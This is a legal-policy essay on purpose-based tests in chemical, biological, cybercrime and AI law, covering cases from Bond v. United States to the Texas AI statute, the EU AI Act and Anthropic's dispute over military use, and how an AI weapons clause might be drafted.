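The chemical and biological weapons treaties both require members to ban on their own territory whatever the treaty forbids governments to do. Only the chemical treaty explicitly requires criminal penalties, according to *Commentary to the Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment*, a guide to a proposed treaty that would make work on these weapons an international crime. Courts in some countries can apply a treaty directly, but in the United States the chemical treaty is not self-executing, which means nobody could go to prison for breaking it until Congress passed a statute.

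A government that keeps poison for a purpose outside the treaty's exceptions almost certainly means to use it in war or against its own people. Private citizens have many other reasons that aren't peaceful, such as jealousy, revenge and practical jokes. They also have more to lose from a vague rule, because they can go to prison for misjudging an exception, while a government would face a dispute in The Hague.

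Section 229, the main offence in the U.S. Code's chapter on chemical weapons, makes it a crime to knowingly make, acquire, possess, use or threaten to use a chemical weapon. Section 229F repeats the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon, including the types-and-quantities test. Its permitted purposes include any peaceful purpose related to industry, farming, research, medicine "or other activity". The definition sets no minimum amount of harm and doesn't mention war.

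Suppose a man buys a strong laxative to put in a colleague's coffee as revenge. Enough of it could incapacitate the colleague for a day, which makes it a toxic chemical, and revenge isn't a peaceful purpose. Read literally, the statute makes the laxative a chemical weapon as soon as he buys it. He could face any number of years in prison, and if the colleague died, the sentence would be life imprisonment or death.

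### A burnt thumb in Pennsylvania

Chief Justice John Roberts set out the facts in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, learned in 2006 that her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant and that the father was Bond's husband. Bond stole an arsenic compound from the chemical manufacturer where she worked and bought on Amazon some potassium dichromate, which photographers use in printing. Both chemicals can kill in high enough doses, but Bond hoped to give Haynes a rash.

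Between November 2006 and June 2007, Bond went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on her car door, mailbox and door knob. The chemicals were easy to see, and Haynes avoided them all but once, when she burned her thumb and rinsed it with water. She repeatedly called the local police, who took no action and eventually told her to contact the post office. Postal inspectors installed cameras, which filmed Bond stealing an envelope and putting potassium dichromate in the muffler of Haynes's car.

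Federal prosecutors charged Bond with two counts of stealing mail and two of possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and the New York Times reported that she received a six-year sentence. Her lawyers argued that "peaceful" in the statute meant "not warlike", so the statute did not cover a private feud, but the appeals court disagreed.

All nine Supreme Court justices voted to overturn the chemical weapons conviction, but they split six to three on the reason. Roberts, writing for the majority, relied on the division of work between the federal government and the states. The states prosecute most ordinary crime, and courts assume that Congress doesn't mean to take over that work unless it clearly indicates otherwise. Roberts found no clear indication in section 229. He thought the statute ambiguous because it defined "chemical weapon" improbably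 broadly, reading it literally would have serious consequences, and a treaty about war and terrorism gave no apparent reason to read it that way.

He therefore turned to ordinary English. An educated speaker, he wrote, would not say that Bond had used a chemical weapon, given both the chemicals and what she did with them. The same substances might count as a chemical weapon if somebody used them to poison a city's water supply. On the government's reading, he added, a parent who considers killing the family's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar possesses a chemical weapon. Pennsylvania could already deal with Bond under its laws against assault, reckless endangerment and harassment.

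Justice Antonin Scalia thought the text plainly covered Bond, so he considered whether the Constitution let Congress pass it and concluded that it did not. In his view, Congress may make laws to help the president make treaties, for example by paying negotiators, but that gives it no power to carry out a treaty once made. Otherwise, he warned, the government could sign a convention against polygamy and use it to rewrite the states' inheritance laws. Justice Clarence Thomas argued that treaties themselves may deal only with relations between nations. Justice Samuel Alito accepted that a treaty could properly address the control of real chemical weapons, but not the punishment of local assaults.

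### Whether the text was ambiguous

Scalia has the better argument about the statute's text. When a statute defines a term, judges normally consult its everyday meaning only if the definition is unclear, and this definition is very clear. The ABA Journal's *Romantic-rival injury attempt isn't covered by federal chemical-weapons law, SCOTUS says* quotes his mocking summary of the majority's rule: "Whatever has improbably broad, deeply serious, and apparently unnecessary consequences … is ambiguous!" A commentator at Marquette University Law School also found his textual argument persuasive.

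Scalia's best evidence is in a footnote. The statute has a separate exemption for pepper spray and other personal self-defence devices, which Congress would hardly have needed if the ban covered only warfare and terrorism. Scalia used the exemption to answer Bond's argument about the word "peaceful", but it also counts against the majority's reading.

Congress probably didn't intend to make poisoning goldfish a federal crime. More likely, it borrowed a definition written for governments without working out how it would apply to household chemicals. Scalia would have read the statute literally and then held that Congress lacked the power to apply it to Bond. That would have put other federal poisoning cases in doubt, unless Congress's power over interstate commerce could support them. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* notes that the commerce question was not before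 the Court.

The majority avoided that result by making the law vaguer. Scalia asked whether the detergent under the sink becomes a chemical weapon if someone uses it to poison a neighbourhood water fountain. It plainly does under the statute's literal text, but the majority's reading leaves a defendant to guess how a judge will weigh the chemical against the circumstances. According to FindLaw, an appeals court had earlier held that section 229 was not vague as applied to Bond, so the uncertainty came from the majority's reading.

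The ruling also makes a purpose test less able to cover poisons that nobody has yet thought of, which is one of the main reasons for having one. If judges ask whether an ordinary person would associate a chemical with warfare, they are in effect using an informal list of war gases, and a new poison would not be on it. This problem is limited because judges also consider how the defendant used the chemical. Roberts cited the prosecution of a man whose homemade chlorine bomb forced a residential neighbourhood to evacuate.

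### Where lower courts have drawn the line

Most of the later cases concern ricin, a toxin, and come under section 175, the biological weapons statute, which also covers toxins. Jeff Levenderis made ricin from castor beans in his Ohio kitchen in about 2000 and kept it in a coffee can in his freezer for a decade. When the FBI removed the can in January 2011, it held 35.9 grams, enough to kill more than 250 people. He had considered putting some in his stepfather's soup. He had also thought of setting fire to his house and hanging bottles of ricin in the doorways, so that firefighters would stay out and let him die.

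In *United States v. Levenderis* (2015), the Sixth Circuit judges accepted that *Bond* also applied to section 175. They asked whether the type of toxin and its intended use fitted the ordinary meaning of "biological weapon", and decided that they did. The toxin was ricin, which has no known antidote and is on Schedule 1 of the chemical treaty. Courthouse News quotes their conclusion that Levenderis's conduct had "the potential to cause mass harm", because his plan could have exposed firefighters and residents. They upheld his six-year sentence.

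Cheng Le had a stronger argument that his crime was local. In December 2014 he ordered a bottle of vitamin pills, one of them to contain ricin, from an FBI employee posing as a seller on a hidden online market. He argued that he had only helped with a single murder. The Second Circuit replied in *United States v. Le* (2018) that the type of toxin and its use must be weighed together, so a very deadly poison can count as a weapon even if the buyer has only one victim in mind. The court also noted that Le had boasted of buyers "lining up". Its reliance on his use of the internet and the post is less convincing for distinguishing his case from Bond's, since Bond had shopped on Amazon. Le received 16 years in prison for this and two related offences.

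Mercury is a harder case than ricin because few people think of it as a weapon. Martin Kimber scattered liquid mercury at the Albany Medical Center four times because he was angry about his care and his bill. In *United States v. Kimber* (2015), the Second Circuit held that section 229 applied because he was trying to frighten the public away from a regionally important hospital. He also had to pay the hospital about $200,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Kimber Sentenced To 14 Years In Prison For Chemical Weapon Attack*. Mercury sounds no more like a weapon of war than potassium dichromate does, so Kimber differed from Bond in where he put the chemical and how many people he meant to scare.

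In April 2020 Christopher Perez falsely claimed on Facebook that he had paid someone with COVID-19 to lick everything in two San Antonio grocery shops. Prosecutors charged him with a hoax about a biological weapons attack. In *United States v. Perez* (2022), the Fifth Circuit agreed that section 175 has an unwritten exception for purely local crimes, but declined to draw a bright line around it. The court thought that spreading a dangerous virus through two shops would not have been purely local. It upheld the conviction but sent his 15-month sentence back because the trial court had miscalculated it.

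In these cases the defendant lost if the substance was exceptionally deadly or if the act could have hurt or frightened many strangers. Using a mild irritant against one person is left to state law. Someone who uses a moderately dangerous chemical against one person still can't tell whether the federal statute applies. Scalia suspected that the statute would not survive this vagueness. It has, but mainly because most of the cases have not been close.

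### Who has to prove the purpose

American prosecutors must prove every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Section 175(a), which carries up to life in prison, requires proof that the defendant had a germ or toxin "for use as a weapon", which includes any purpose that isn't peaceful. If the jury can't tell why the defendant had it, they must acquit.

In October 2001, soon after the first anthrax letters, Congress added a charge that is easier to prove. Section 175(b), as printed in the U.S. Code's *Biological Weapons* (2017) chapter, punishes anyone who knowingly possesses a type or quantity "not reasonably justified by a prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purpose". This makes failing the treaty's types-and-quantities test a separate crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors must still prove that the stock has no reasonable justification,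 but they don't have to establish what the holder was planning. A defendant who offers no explanation takes a risk, because jurors may find it hard to think of an innocent one.

The rules for seizing material shift part of the burden of proof to its owner. The U.S. Congress' *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989* (1990) lets the government confiscate germs if it persuades a court that they more likely than not have "no apparent justification". The owner can then get them back by proving that they were for a peaceful purpose and that the type and quantity were reasonable for it. An owner whose purpose stays unclear can therefore lose the germs without going to prison. This is sensible because a mistaken seizure does much less damage than a mistaken conviction.

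Section 229 doesn't specify who has to prove what a chemical was for. The treaty's similar wording arguably puts the burden on the country that claims an exception. But in a criminal court the defendant is presumed innocent, and a chemical held for a peaceful purpose isn't a weapon, so the prosecution should have to prove that the purpose was not peaceful. For a civil penalty of up to $100,000, the government needs to show only that a violation is more likely than not.

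Under Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996, an object is not a chemical weapon if the person intends it only for permitted purposes, and the court must consider types and quantities when deciding what the person intended. An excessive amount is therefore evidence of a prohibited purpose, whereas under the American statute it can defeat the exception by itself. The Act has no express rule on who must prove the intention. But an accused who claims not to have known or suspected that the object was a chemical weapon must prove that claim, which suggests that the prosecution must prove the intention. In 2015 an English jury convicted a Liverpool programmer who had tried to buy ricin online from an undercover FBI agent. He said he was merely curious, and the judge sentenced him to eight years in prison.

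Prosecutors don't have to prove purpose if the law also bans possession of particular things. In the United States, possessing certain listed germs and toxins without registering is a crime, whatever they are for. Possessing the smallpox virus without the health secretary's authority carries at least 25 years in prison. Congress found that no private person or company had a legitimate reason to hold the virus without government permission, so it saw no need for a peaceful-purpose exception. But a list can omit a dangerous substance. Emptywheel's *In Dismissing Ricin Charge Against White Supremacist* quotes a judge who threw out a charge of possessing unregistered ricin because the statutory definition omitted it. The judge noted that section 175(a) still made it a crime to have ricin as a weapon.

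### The investigation of Steve Kurtz

Steve Kurtz taught art at the University at Buffalo and belonged to a group that made exhibitions about biotechnology. On 11 May 2004 he woke to find that his wife, Hope, had died in the night, and he called the emergency services. The police noticed laboratory equipment and dishes of bacteria and called the FBI. Agents in protective suits searched the house and took his computers, books and bacteria. The authorities found that Hope had died of heart failure. Health officials declared the house safe within about a week.

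The bacteria were common, harmless strains for use in art projects. But subpoenas to other artists showed that a grand jury was investigating possible violations of section 175. It never charged Kurtz under that section, but indicted him for mail and wire fraud over how he and a geneticist, Robert Ferrell, had obtained $256 worth of bacteria from a supplier. The charges carried up to 20 years in prison. Ferrell pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. In April 2008 a federal judge dismissed the case against Kurtz because the indictment, even if true, didn't describe a crime.

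The police had good reason to ask about a home laboratory next to a dead woman, and they had their answer within days. Section 175 protected Kurtz from a weapons conviction, since art is a peaceful purpose and the bacteria were harmless. He could still be investigated, because under a purpose-based ban unusual but lawful equipment is a reason to look into the owner's motives. The fraud case then kept him under threat of prison for almost four years.

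### Limits for an AI statute

A country that implemented an AI treaty by copying the chemical weapons model might forbid anyone to develop, possess or use "any AI system capable of causing harm, except where intended for peaceful purposes". A pupil who had a chatbot write a cruel poem about a classmate would have used a banned system, as would a tenant who used one to forge a landlord's reference. The clause would reach further than section 229, because a toxic chemical must be able to injure a body, while an AI system can harm someone's feelings, bank account or reputation.

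Prosecutors would ignore nearly all of this. A statute could also require a senior official to approve each prosecution, as Britain's requires the attorney general to do. But this probably would not have saved Bond, because the Justice Department defended her prosecution up to the Supreme Court, and the approval step would have come too late to prevent the search of Kurtz's house.

Legislators could do more by confining the offence to people who intend severe harm, such as causing many deaths or cutting off a city's electricity. American judges have in effect read a limit like this into the weapons statutes, but a legislature can write it down in advance, which would answer Scalia's complaint about fair notice. The limit should cover more than deaths, since an AI attack that emptied a country's bank accounts might kill nobody. OPCW Synthesis' *CBW Criminalisation and Universal Jurisdiction*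 (2001) objected to a proposed test of "lethal intent" for biological weapons because it would have made supposedly non-lethal ones respectable.

A limit on scale is easier to evade. The *Commentary to the Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment* rejects a minimum size for weapons offences because it would give a "safe harbor" to anyone who deliberately stayed below it. It leaves trivial cases to prosecutors' discretion, which did not protect Bond. The safe-harbor objection also applies to a rule about the size of a model or the number of copies someone holds. It is much weaker against a rule about intended harm, because a person who plans a blackout can't escape that rule by using a smaller model.

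The statute could also apply only to certain actors, such as governments and the companies that train the most capable models. The pupil would then be dealt with by their school, and the tenant under the ordinary law of fraud. But this limit would also exclude a terrorist who used somebody else's model, so the offence of intending mass harm should apply to everyone. Engineers also need some protection. The draft convention gives a defence to people who reasonably believed their work was lawful, which would cover a programmer whose employer had lied about what a model was for.

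The law could also require developers to keep records and explain what a powerful model is for. If the explanation was poor, a regulator could suspend the project or impose a fine without proving a hostile purpose. Prosecutors would still have to prove that purpose beyond reasonable doubt to send anyone to prison for building a weapon.

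## Purpose tests already used for software and AI

Purpose tests for software date from about 2001, when the Council of Europe opened the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, for signature. The treaty requires its members to punish people who trade in programs meant for breaking into computers. Texas, the European Union and Britain have since written similar tests for AI. Some of these depend on what a developer intended, and others on how the developer built the system, what it told customers, or what happened when people used the system.

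### Hacking tools under the Budapest Convention

Companies pay security testers to attack their computers, and the testers use many of the same programs as criminals. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention is meant to separate the two groups. It covers anyone who makes, sells, distributes or possesses a program "designed or adapted primarily" for illegal access, illegal interception, or interference with data or computer systems. In *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Rotenberg (2025) counted 76 parties to the Budapest Convention.

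The drafters considered and rejected two simpler rules, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report. The first would have covered only tools designed exclusively or specifically for crime. They feared that this would create "insurmountable difficulties of proof", presumably because a defendant could escape conviction by naming one legitimate use. The League of Nations committee had met the same difficulty with equipment for gas warfare. The second rule would have covered every tool and made guilt depend on intent alone.

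Under the convention's compromise, a program is covered only if it is "objectively designed, or adapted, primarily" for an offence, and the accused must also intend somebody to use it for one. A crowbar would fail the first part of this test even if a burglar used it, because nobody designs crowbars mainly for burglary. The convention doesn't shift the burden of proof, so prosecutors normally have to prove both parts.

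For stolen passwords, the offence depends on intent rather than design, because a password opens an account for whoever types it. Countries may also require a person to possess several tools or passwords before prosecutors can charge them. The Council of Europe explains that the number "goes directly to proving criminal intent", which makes this a small types-and-quantities test. The test works for passwords, since few people have an innocent reason to hold 40,000 belonging to strangers, but it works badly for programs because a hacker needs only one copy.

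Article 6 doesn't cover tools made for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system, so a firm can sell a password-cracking program to companies that want to find out which employees have weak passwords.

Germany's version of the offence alarmed security professionals, and some challenged it in the constitutional court. In 2009 the court rejected their complaints but read the law narrowly. It held that the offence covers only programs developed for crime, not those merely suitable for it, and that this purpose must show outwardly, for example in the program itself or in its advertising. On this reading, a general chatbot that can write attack code would fall outside the offence, while a copy fine-tuned and sold for breaking into networks could fall within it.

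### The UN convention and the researchers' objection

The UN General Assembly adopted its own cybercrime convention in December 2024 and opened it for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Article 11, reprinted in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), closely follows Article 6 of the Budapest Convention. It has the same design test, requirement of criminal intent and exception for authorised testing, but also covers "obtaining" a tool.

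The convention is not yet in force. According to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026), 96 countries had signed it by 4 December 2026, but only three had ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The United States had not signed.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a hospital's booking site will show anyone's records to a visitor who changes a number in the web address. She writes a short program to check, finds that she is right and tells the hospital. She meant well, but she opened the records on purpose and without permission, which can be enough for illegal access under Article 7. If so, her program was a tool for committing an offence, and the exception doesn't help her because nobody authorised the test.

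The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, raised this problem during the negotiations in a letter on behalf of 124 researchers and organisations. It argued that researchers can't practically ask permission for each flaw they might find, since nobody knows about the flaws beforehand. It wanted the treaty to exempt good-faith research and to require an intent to cause damage, defraud or harm. The final text allows countries to require "dishonest or criminal intent" for illegal access but doesn't oblige them to. SIIA, an American software trade group, complained in its *Industry Letter UN Convention Against Cybercrime* (2024) that the gap could also undermine work on AI safety.

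The treaty partly answers this concern by letting countries limit the offence of illegal access to people who break through security measures, and by requiring intent for every offence. EFF acknowledged in its letter that the core offences closely mirror those of the Budapest Convention. According to an article in CyberScoop, the treaty won't directly change existing computer crime laws, but countries with less developed laws may copy its text, and authoritarian governments may use the treaty against researchers.

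The researchers are right about the risk, but it comes from the offence of illegal access. Article 11 bans tools meant for that offence, so it can be no more precise than the offence itself. An AI treaty that banned models meant for "harmful manipulation" would have the same weakness unless it defined the term.

Some governments already want a protocol that adds offences to the UN Cybercrime Convention, and states are due to discuss one in January. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that China would criminalise intentionally spreading false information with AI. Russia would add the criminal use of AI and a catch-all for other intentional unlawful acts that cause substantial harm through computer systems. Norway opposes new offences where the technology doesn't materially change the nature, scale or impact of the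 conduct. Norway has the better argument, because the convention's wording is neutral about technology and can already apply to a fraudster who uses a chatbot. A vague AI offence would mostly give governments another way to prosecute speech.

### Intent under the Texas AI law

Texas has banned the development and use of AI for certain purposes since 1 January 2026. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) forbids developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" suicide or other self-harm, harm to another person, or crime. It also forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group.

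Two of the Texas bans apply only to a developer with a "sole intent". One concerns AI systems meant to infringe people's constitutional rights, and the other concerns systems for producing child sexual abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes. A developer who also had some lawful use in mind could argue that the ban doesn't apply. Under Britain's Chemical Weapons Act, by contrast, having a lawful purpose as well as a prohibited one doesn't exempt a chemical.

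The Texas law also limits the use of effects as evidence of intent. Suppose a landlord's screening program rejects 60 per cent of black applicants and 30 per cent of equally qualified white ones. Under the law, this disparity "is not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate". The state could still combine the figures with other evidence, such as an email in which a manager acknowledges them and tells the engineers not to change the program. Even then, the landlord could say that he tolerated the gap to save money and never wanted it.

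Only the attorney general can enforce the law. After a consumer complains, he can demand a high-level description of the system's purpose, intended use, training data and safeguards. Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025) notes that he cannot investigate under this law without a complaint, although he can act on violations he finds in investigations under other state laws.

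He must then give the company 60 days to fix the violation before he sues. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and from $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, with daily fines for continuing violations. The law also creates a rebuttable presumption that the defendant used reasonable care. This is odd because the bans on developers depend on intent, so a developer who is merely careless doesn't break them.

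A defendant isn't liable when somebody else misuses its system, or for a violation it discovers through its own testing. The law forbids developing AI with a banned intent, but the attorney general can't seek a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed.

In October 2026 Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Attorney General Ken Paxton's office said that mass shooters had been "aided and abetted" and vulnerable people encouraged to commit suicide (Klibanoff 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). These harms are close to those the AI law describes, but the state sued under its deceptive trade practices laws (Smalley 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). It is seeking up to $10,000 per violation and a court-appointed expert to approve new models.

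The choice makes sense. To win under the AI law's ban on encouraging suicide or violence, Texas would have to show that OpenAI intentionally aimed at those results, and a company has no obvious reason to want its customers to die. In a deception case, the state can compare what OpenAI told the public about safety with what ChatGPT did. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) describes Paxton as an aggressive enforcer of consumer protection and privacy laws against AI companies. His Senate campaign also had financial backing from Elon Musk, who owns a competitor of OpenAI.

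### Declared purpose and effect in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies many systems by their "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents. A program counts as high-risk if it is intended for choosing between job applicants, but the same program doesn't if it is sold for sorting invoices. Providers of high-risk systems have to test and document them.

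Regulators can read a brochure much more easily than a mind. The provider writes the brochure, of course, but it can't easily tell regulators one thing and customers another, because the advertising counts too. If a customer buys the invoice program and uses it to choose staff, the customer takes on the provider's duties. (The Act also has a presumption, based on training compute, for the most capable general-purpose models.)

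Article 5 bans some practices outright, including the use of manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Suppose a gambling company's managers ask only for higher revenue, and its chatbot learns by trial and error that lonely customers bet more after it pretends to be in love with them. A regulator could still rely on the effect, and the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 confirm that the harm need not be intended.

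The Act still allows ordinary advertising and lawful medical treatment. Another ban, on systems that infer people's emotions at work or school, has an exception for medical and safety reasons, similar to the purpose exceptions in the chemical treaty. The bans took effect in February 2025, and since August 2025 companies that break them have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

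In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to amend the Act so that the duties for systems such as the hiring program start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. They also agreed to ban AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban covers systems sold for that purpose and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent it. A provider of a general image generator could therefore break the ban by leaving out safeguards, even if it intended the generator for other uses.

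None of this applies to a system used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". If an army and a police force use the same image-recognition system, only the police use is covered. This exclusion also depends on purpose, and often only the government claiming it can see how the system is used.

### Britain's offence for image generators

A British bill introduced in February 2025 made it an offence to possess, make, adapt or supply a tool "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images. The government announced a maximum sentence of five years. Parliament has since passed the bill as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

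The definition covers electronic information as well as programs, so it can include a file of model weights. Whether it covers a tool depends on what someone made or adapted the tool to do. A general image generator isn't covered merely because a determined user could get an illegal picture out of it, but a version that someone has fine-tuned on abuse images is. Prosecutors can act before the tool's owner creates a picture.

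Such a strict rule can obstruct safety work. A developer testing whether its model can produce these images has to try to make one, which is a crime. In November 2025 the government proposed letting approved developers and child-protection organisations carry out such tests. This resembles the Budapest exception, except that the state gives permission rather than the system's owner.

Britain has also created offences covering "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images of people. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (October 2026) gives the police guidance on these offences.

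### Anthropic's limits on military use

A supplier can also write a purpose test into a contract. In July 2025 the US defence department awarded a contract worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic did not allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but in early 2026 the department insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

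Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

The department argued that obeying the law was its own responsibility and that a supplier should have no veto over military operations. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets alone, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could now do with data bought from commercial brokers. Both arguments have force, because an army can't stop mid-battle to consult its software supplier, and "any lawful purpose" is a weak limit where the law is out of date.

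The dispute also showed that a supplier may know little about what its model is used for. In February the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the military had used Claude, through the contractor Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic would not comment. In March an Anthropic executive told the California court that the company could not see what military users typed into Claude and could not switch it off during an operation. Anthropic could set limits and train Claude to refuse some requests, but it could not check whether users kept to those limits.

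OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department as Anthropic's talks collapsed. It said its models would run only on cloud servers, with its own safety checks and security-cleared staff involved. This arrangement lets a supplier see more of how its models are used, but it may not show the purpose of that use. A request to match a list of names against phone records looks the same whether an agency is tracing foreign spies or watching protesters. To tell the difference, the supplier would need to know whose names they were and why the agency had them.

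### Comparing the four tests

| Rule | Test | Main exception | What the enforcer has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Article 6 and UN Article 11 | Design and intent | Authorised testing or protection | The tool is mainly for crime and the accused meant it for crime |
| Texas AI law | Intent, sometimes sole intent | Misuse by somebody else | What the developer or deployer was aiming at |
| EU high-risk rules | Declared purpose | Exclusively military or security use | What the provider wrote and told customers |
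| EU ban on manipulation | Objective or effect | Exclusively military or security use | A distorting aim or result, and actual or likely harm |
| British image-generator offence | Design | Approved testing, as proposed in 2025 | Somebody made or adapted the tool for abuse images |

Suppose a company sells a program that can copy a voice from a ten-second recording. Publishers use it for audiobooks, and fraudsters use it to phone pensioners in a grandchild's voice.

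A test of intent would catch the fraudsters, because their messages and bank accounts would be evidence of what they intended. It would probably not catch the company, even if its managers suspected where much of their revenue came from, unless one of them had written that suspicion down.

Under a design test, investigators would look at the program. If it came with scripts for emergency phone calls and a way to fake the caller's number, they would have a strong case. If it had no such features, they could not infer its purpose from its design, because audiobook publishers and fraudsters both want a convincing voice.

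The company would pass a test of declared purpose by labelling its product "for audiobooks". The declaration would still give a regulator something to compare with the company's later conduct. If most of its sales went to anonymous buyers who made thousands of short phone calls, the declaration would look false.

A test based on effect would let the regulator count the defrauded pensioners without having to establish anyone's intent. But it would apply only after people had lost their savings, and it could penalise an honest company for what others did with its product. Texas avoids that injustice by not holding developers responsible for other people's misuse, but this also protects dishonest developers.

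Drafters can combine the tests by requiring both or either. The Budapest Convention requires both criminal design and criminal intent, which protects security testers but gives prosecutors two things to prove. The EU's ban on manipulation requires either a forbidden objective or a forbidden effect, so a regulator who can't prove one can try to prove the other. Requiring both suits offences that carry prison sentences, while requiring only one is easier to defend where the penalty is a fine or an order to withdraw a product.

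These laws would be of limited help against a government. The EU's AI Act excludes purely military systems, and according to the Council of Europe's report, the Budapest Convention does not affect conduct under lawful government authority, including action to protect national security. An arms control treaty would have to apply a purpose test to that conduct.

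## What a purpose clause for AI would say

The Chemical Weapons Convention already applies a purpose test to one use of AI. A state that used a model to design a nerve agent for use in war would break the treaty, just as it would if its chemists had designed the agent without AI. No treaty applies such a test to AI that could black out a city or escape its developers' control, so drafters would have to write a new clause for those dangers.

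### What the weapons treaties already cover

The chemical treaty's definition of a toxic chemical, in the text published by the OPCW, applies whatever the "method of production". In the final document of the 2011 BWC Review Conference, the biological treaty's members confirmed that their ban is just as broad, with Article I covering agents that are "artificially created or altered" and applying to advances in any relevant science. It therefore doesn't matter under either treaty whether anyone used AI, as Sundaram points out in *Understanding AI-Enabled Biological Threats*.

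Article I of the biological treaty forbids states to develop biological weapons, and development has always been a workflow. INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (2025) argues that a ban on weapons can fall short when the weapon is a "workflow" of data, design tools and DNA synthesis, but this is mainly a problem for inspectors. *Redefining Biological Weapons* (Borkar, Kumar and Connors, 2025) argues that the treaty implicitly focuses on harm to people, animals and plants, and should cover infrastructure too. The members' statements do have that focus, but Article I doesn't mention victims, so it already covers a bacterium bred to spoil an enemy's fuel, which has no peaceful justification.

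Neither treaty restricts AI models. A file of weights that can propose new nerve agents is not a toxic chemical or a munition, so a company can own one without declaring it. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by fifteen experts, acknowledges that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. AI companies test their own models, but according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, they typically publish results on pandemics and not on chemical attacks.

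The experts' findings make the treaty's purpose test more important. They write that thousands of chemical relatives of known warfare agents may be about as lethal but fall outside current controls. AI tools can help find these relatives, or ways to make known agents from unlisted ingredients. A customer could then order the synthesis, without buying any chemicals or equipment, from a "cloud laboratory", where robots carry out experiments submitted over the internet. Governments that watched only for suspicious purchases would miss much of this. Like Novichok at first, the new chemicals would not be on the treaty's schedules, but they would still be weapons under Article II if someone meant to poison people with them.

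The report suggests warning signs that governments could look for, such as design requests for highly toxic structures "without legitimate purpose" and rapid work on new ingredients with no clear commercial or research justification. This is close to the biological treaty's "no justification" test, but applied to requests made to a design program rather than to stored biological agents. The report also suggests that companies selling these programs check their customers' identities and stated purposes.

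Another recommendation is that the OPCW explore using AI to map the chemicals surrounding known warfare agents, including new ways to make them, which a weapons chemist would also want. The OPCW's map would be lawful because it is for protection, but any government could use the same exception to make its own. Ghionis (2025), in *Advances in Artificial Intelligence and Challenges to the Convention*, warned the treaty's members of "creeping legitimisation", in which AI gradually blurs the line between permitted and prohibited work. If thirty governments each kept a catalogue of untested nerve agents for defensive reasons, such catalogues would soon seem normal.

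None of the report's sixteen recommendations would change the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon. A presentation by Hotchkiss and Mousannif in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* describes the group's analysis as purely scientific and technical, with the politics left to the OPCW's director-general and the member states. At the Executive Council in March 2026, the European Union (2026) welcomed the report, while India (2026) only took note of its recommendations and asked for consultations among the members.

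### Defining a weapon by what it can do

American regulators have mostly tried to control powerful models through computing power. A 2023 executive order singled out models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. In January 2025 a rule extended export controls from chips to the weights of some models, again using a compute threshold. Within four months the Commerce Department said it would withdraw the rule. In December 2025 the government allowed sales of advanced Nvidia chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

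Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, blame these reversals on officials' failure to specify what would count as turning AI into a weapon. Without that definition, an argument about security became a negotiation about trade. Gupta and Reddie also think compute is a poor measure of danger. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest chatbot models, on modest hardware. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is meant for training a model to pick out the radars and missile systems on American and allied destroyers. A limit on very large training runs would not affect either one.

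Their own definition of AI weaponisation covers the "intentional employment" of an AI system to do harm, whether to bodies, minds or computer systems, to gain an "asymmetric advantage in conflict", or to give someone else substantial help with either. It also covers a system's "objective immediate capability" to do any of these things.

The first limb separates a terrorist who uses a model to make poison from a toxicologist who uses it to study poison. Gupta and Reddie added the second limb because intent is "difficult to prove and insufficient for prevention". A model that can design new pathogens, or find and exploit unknown software flaws, is just as dangerous if someone steals it from a well-meaning developer. Such a model counts as weaponised under the second limb because of what it can do, whatever its developer says it is for.

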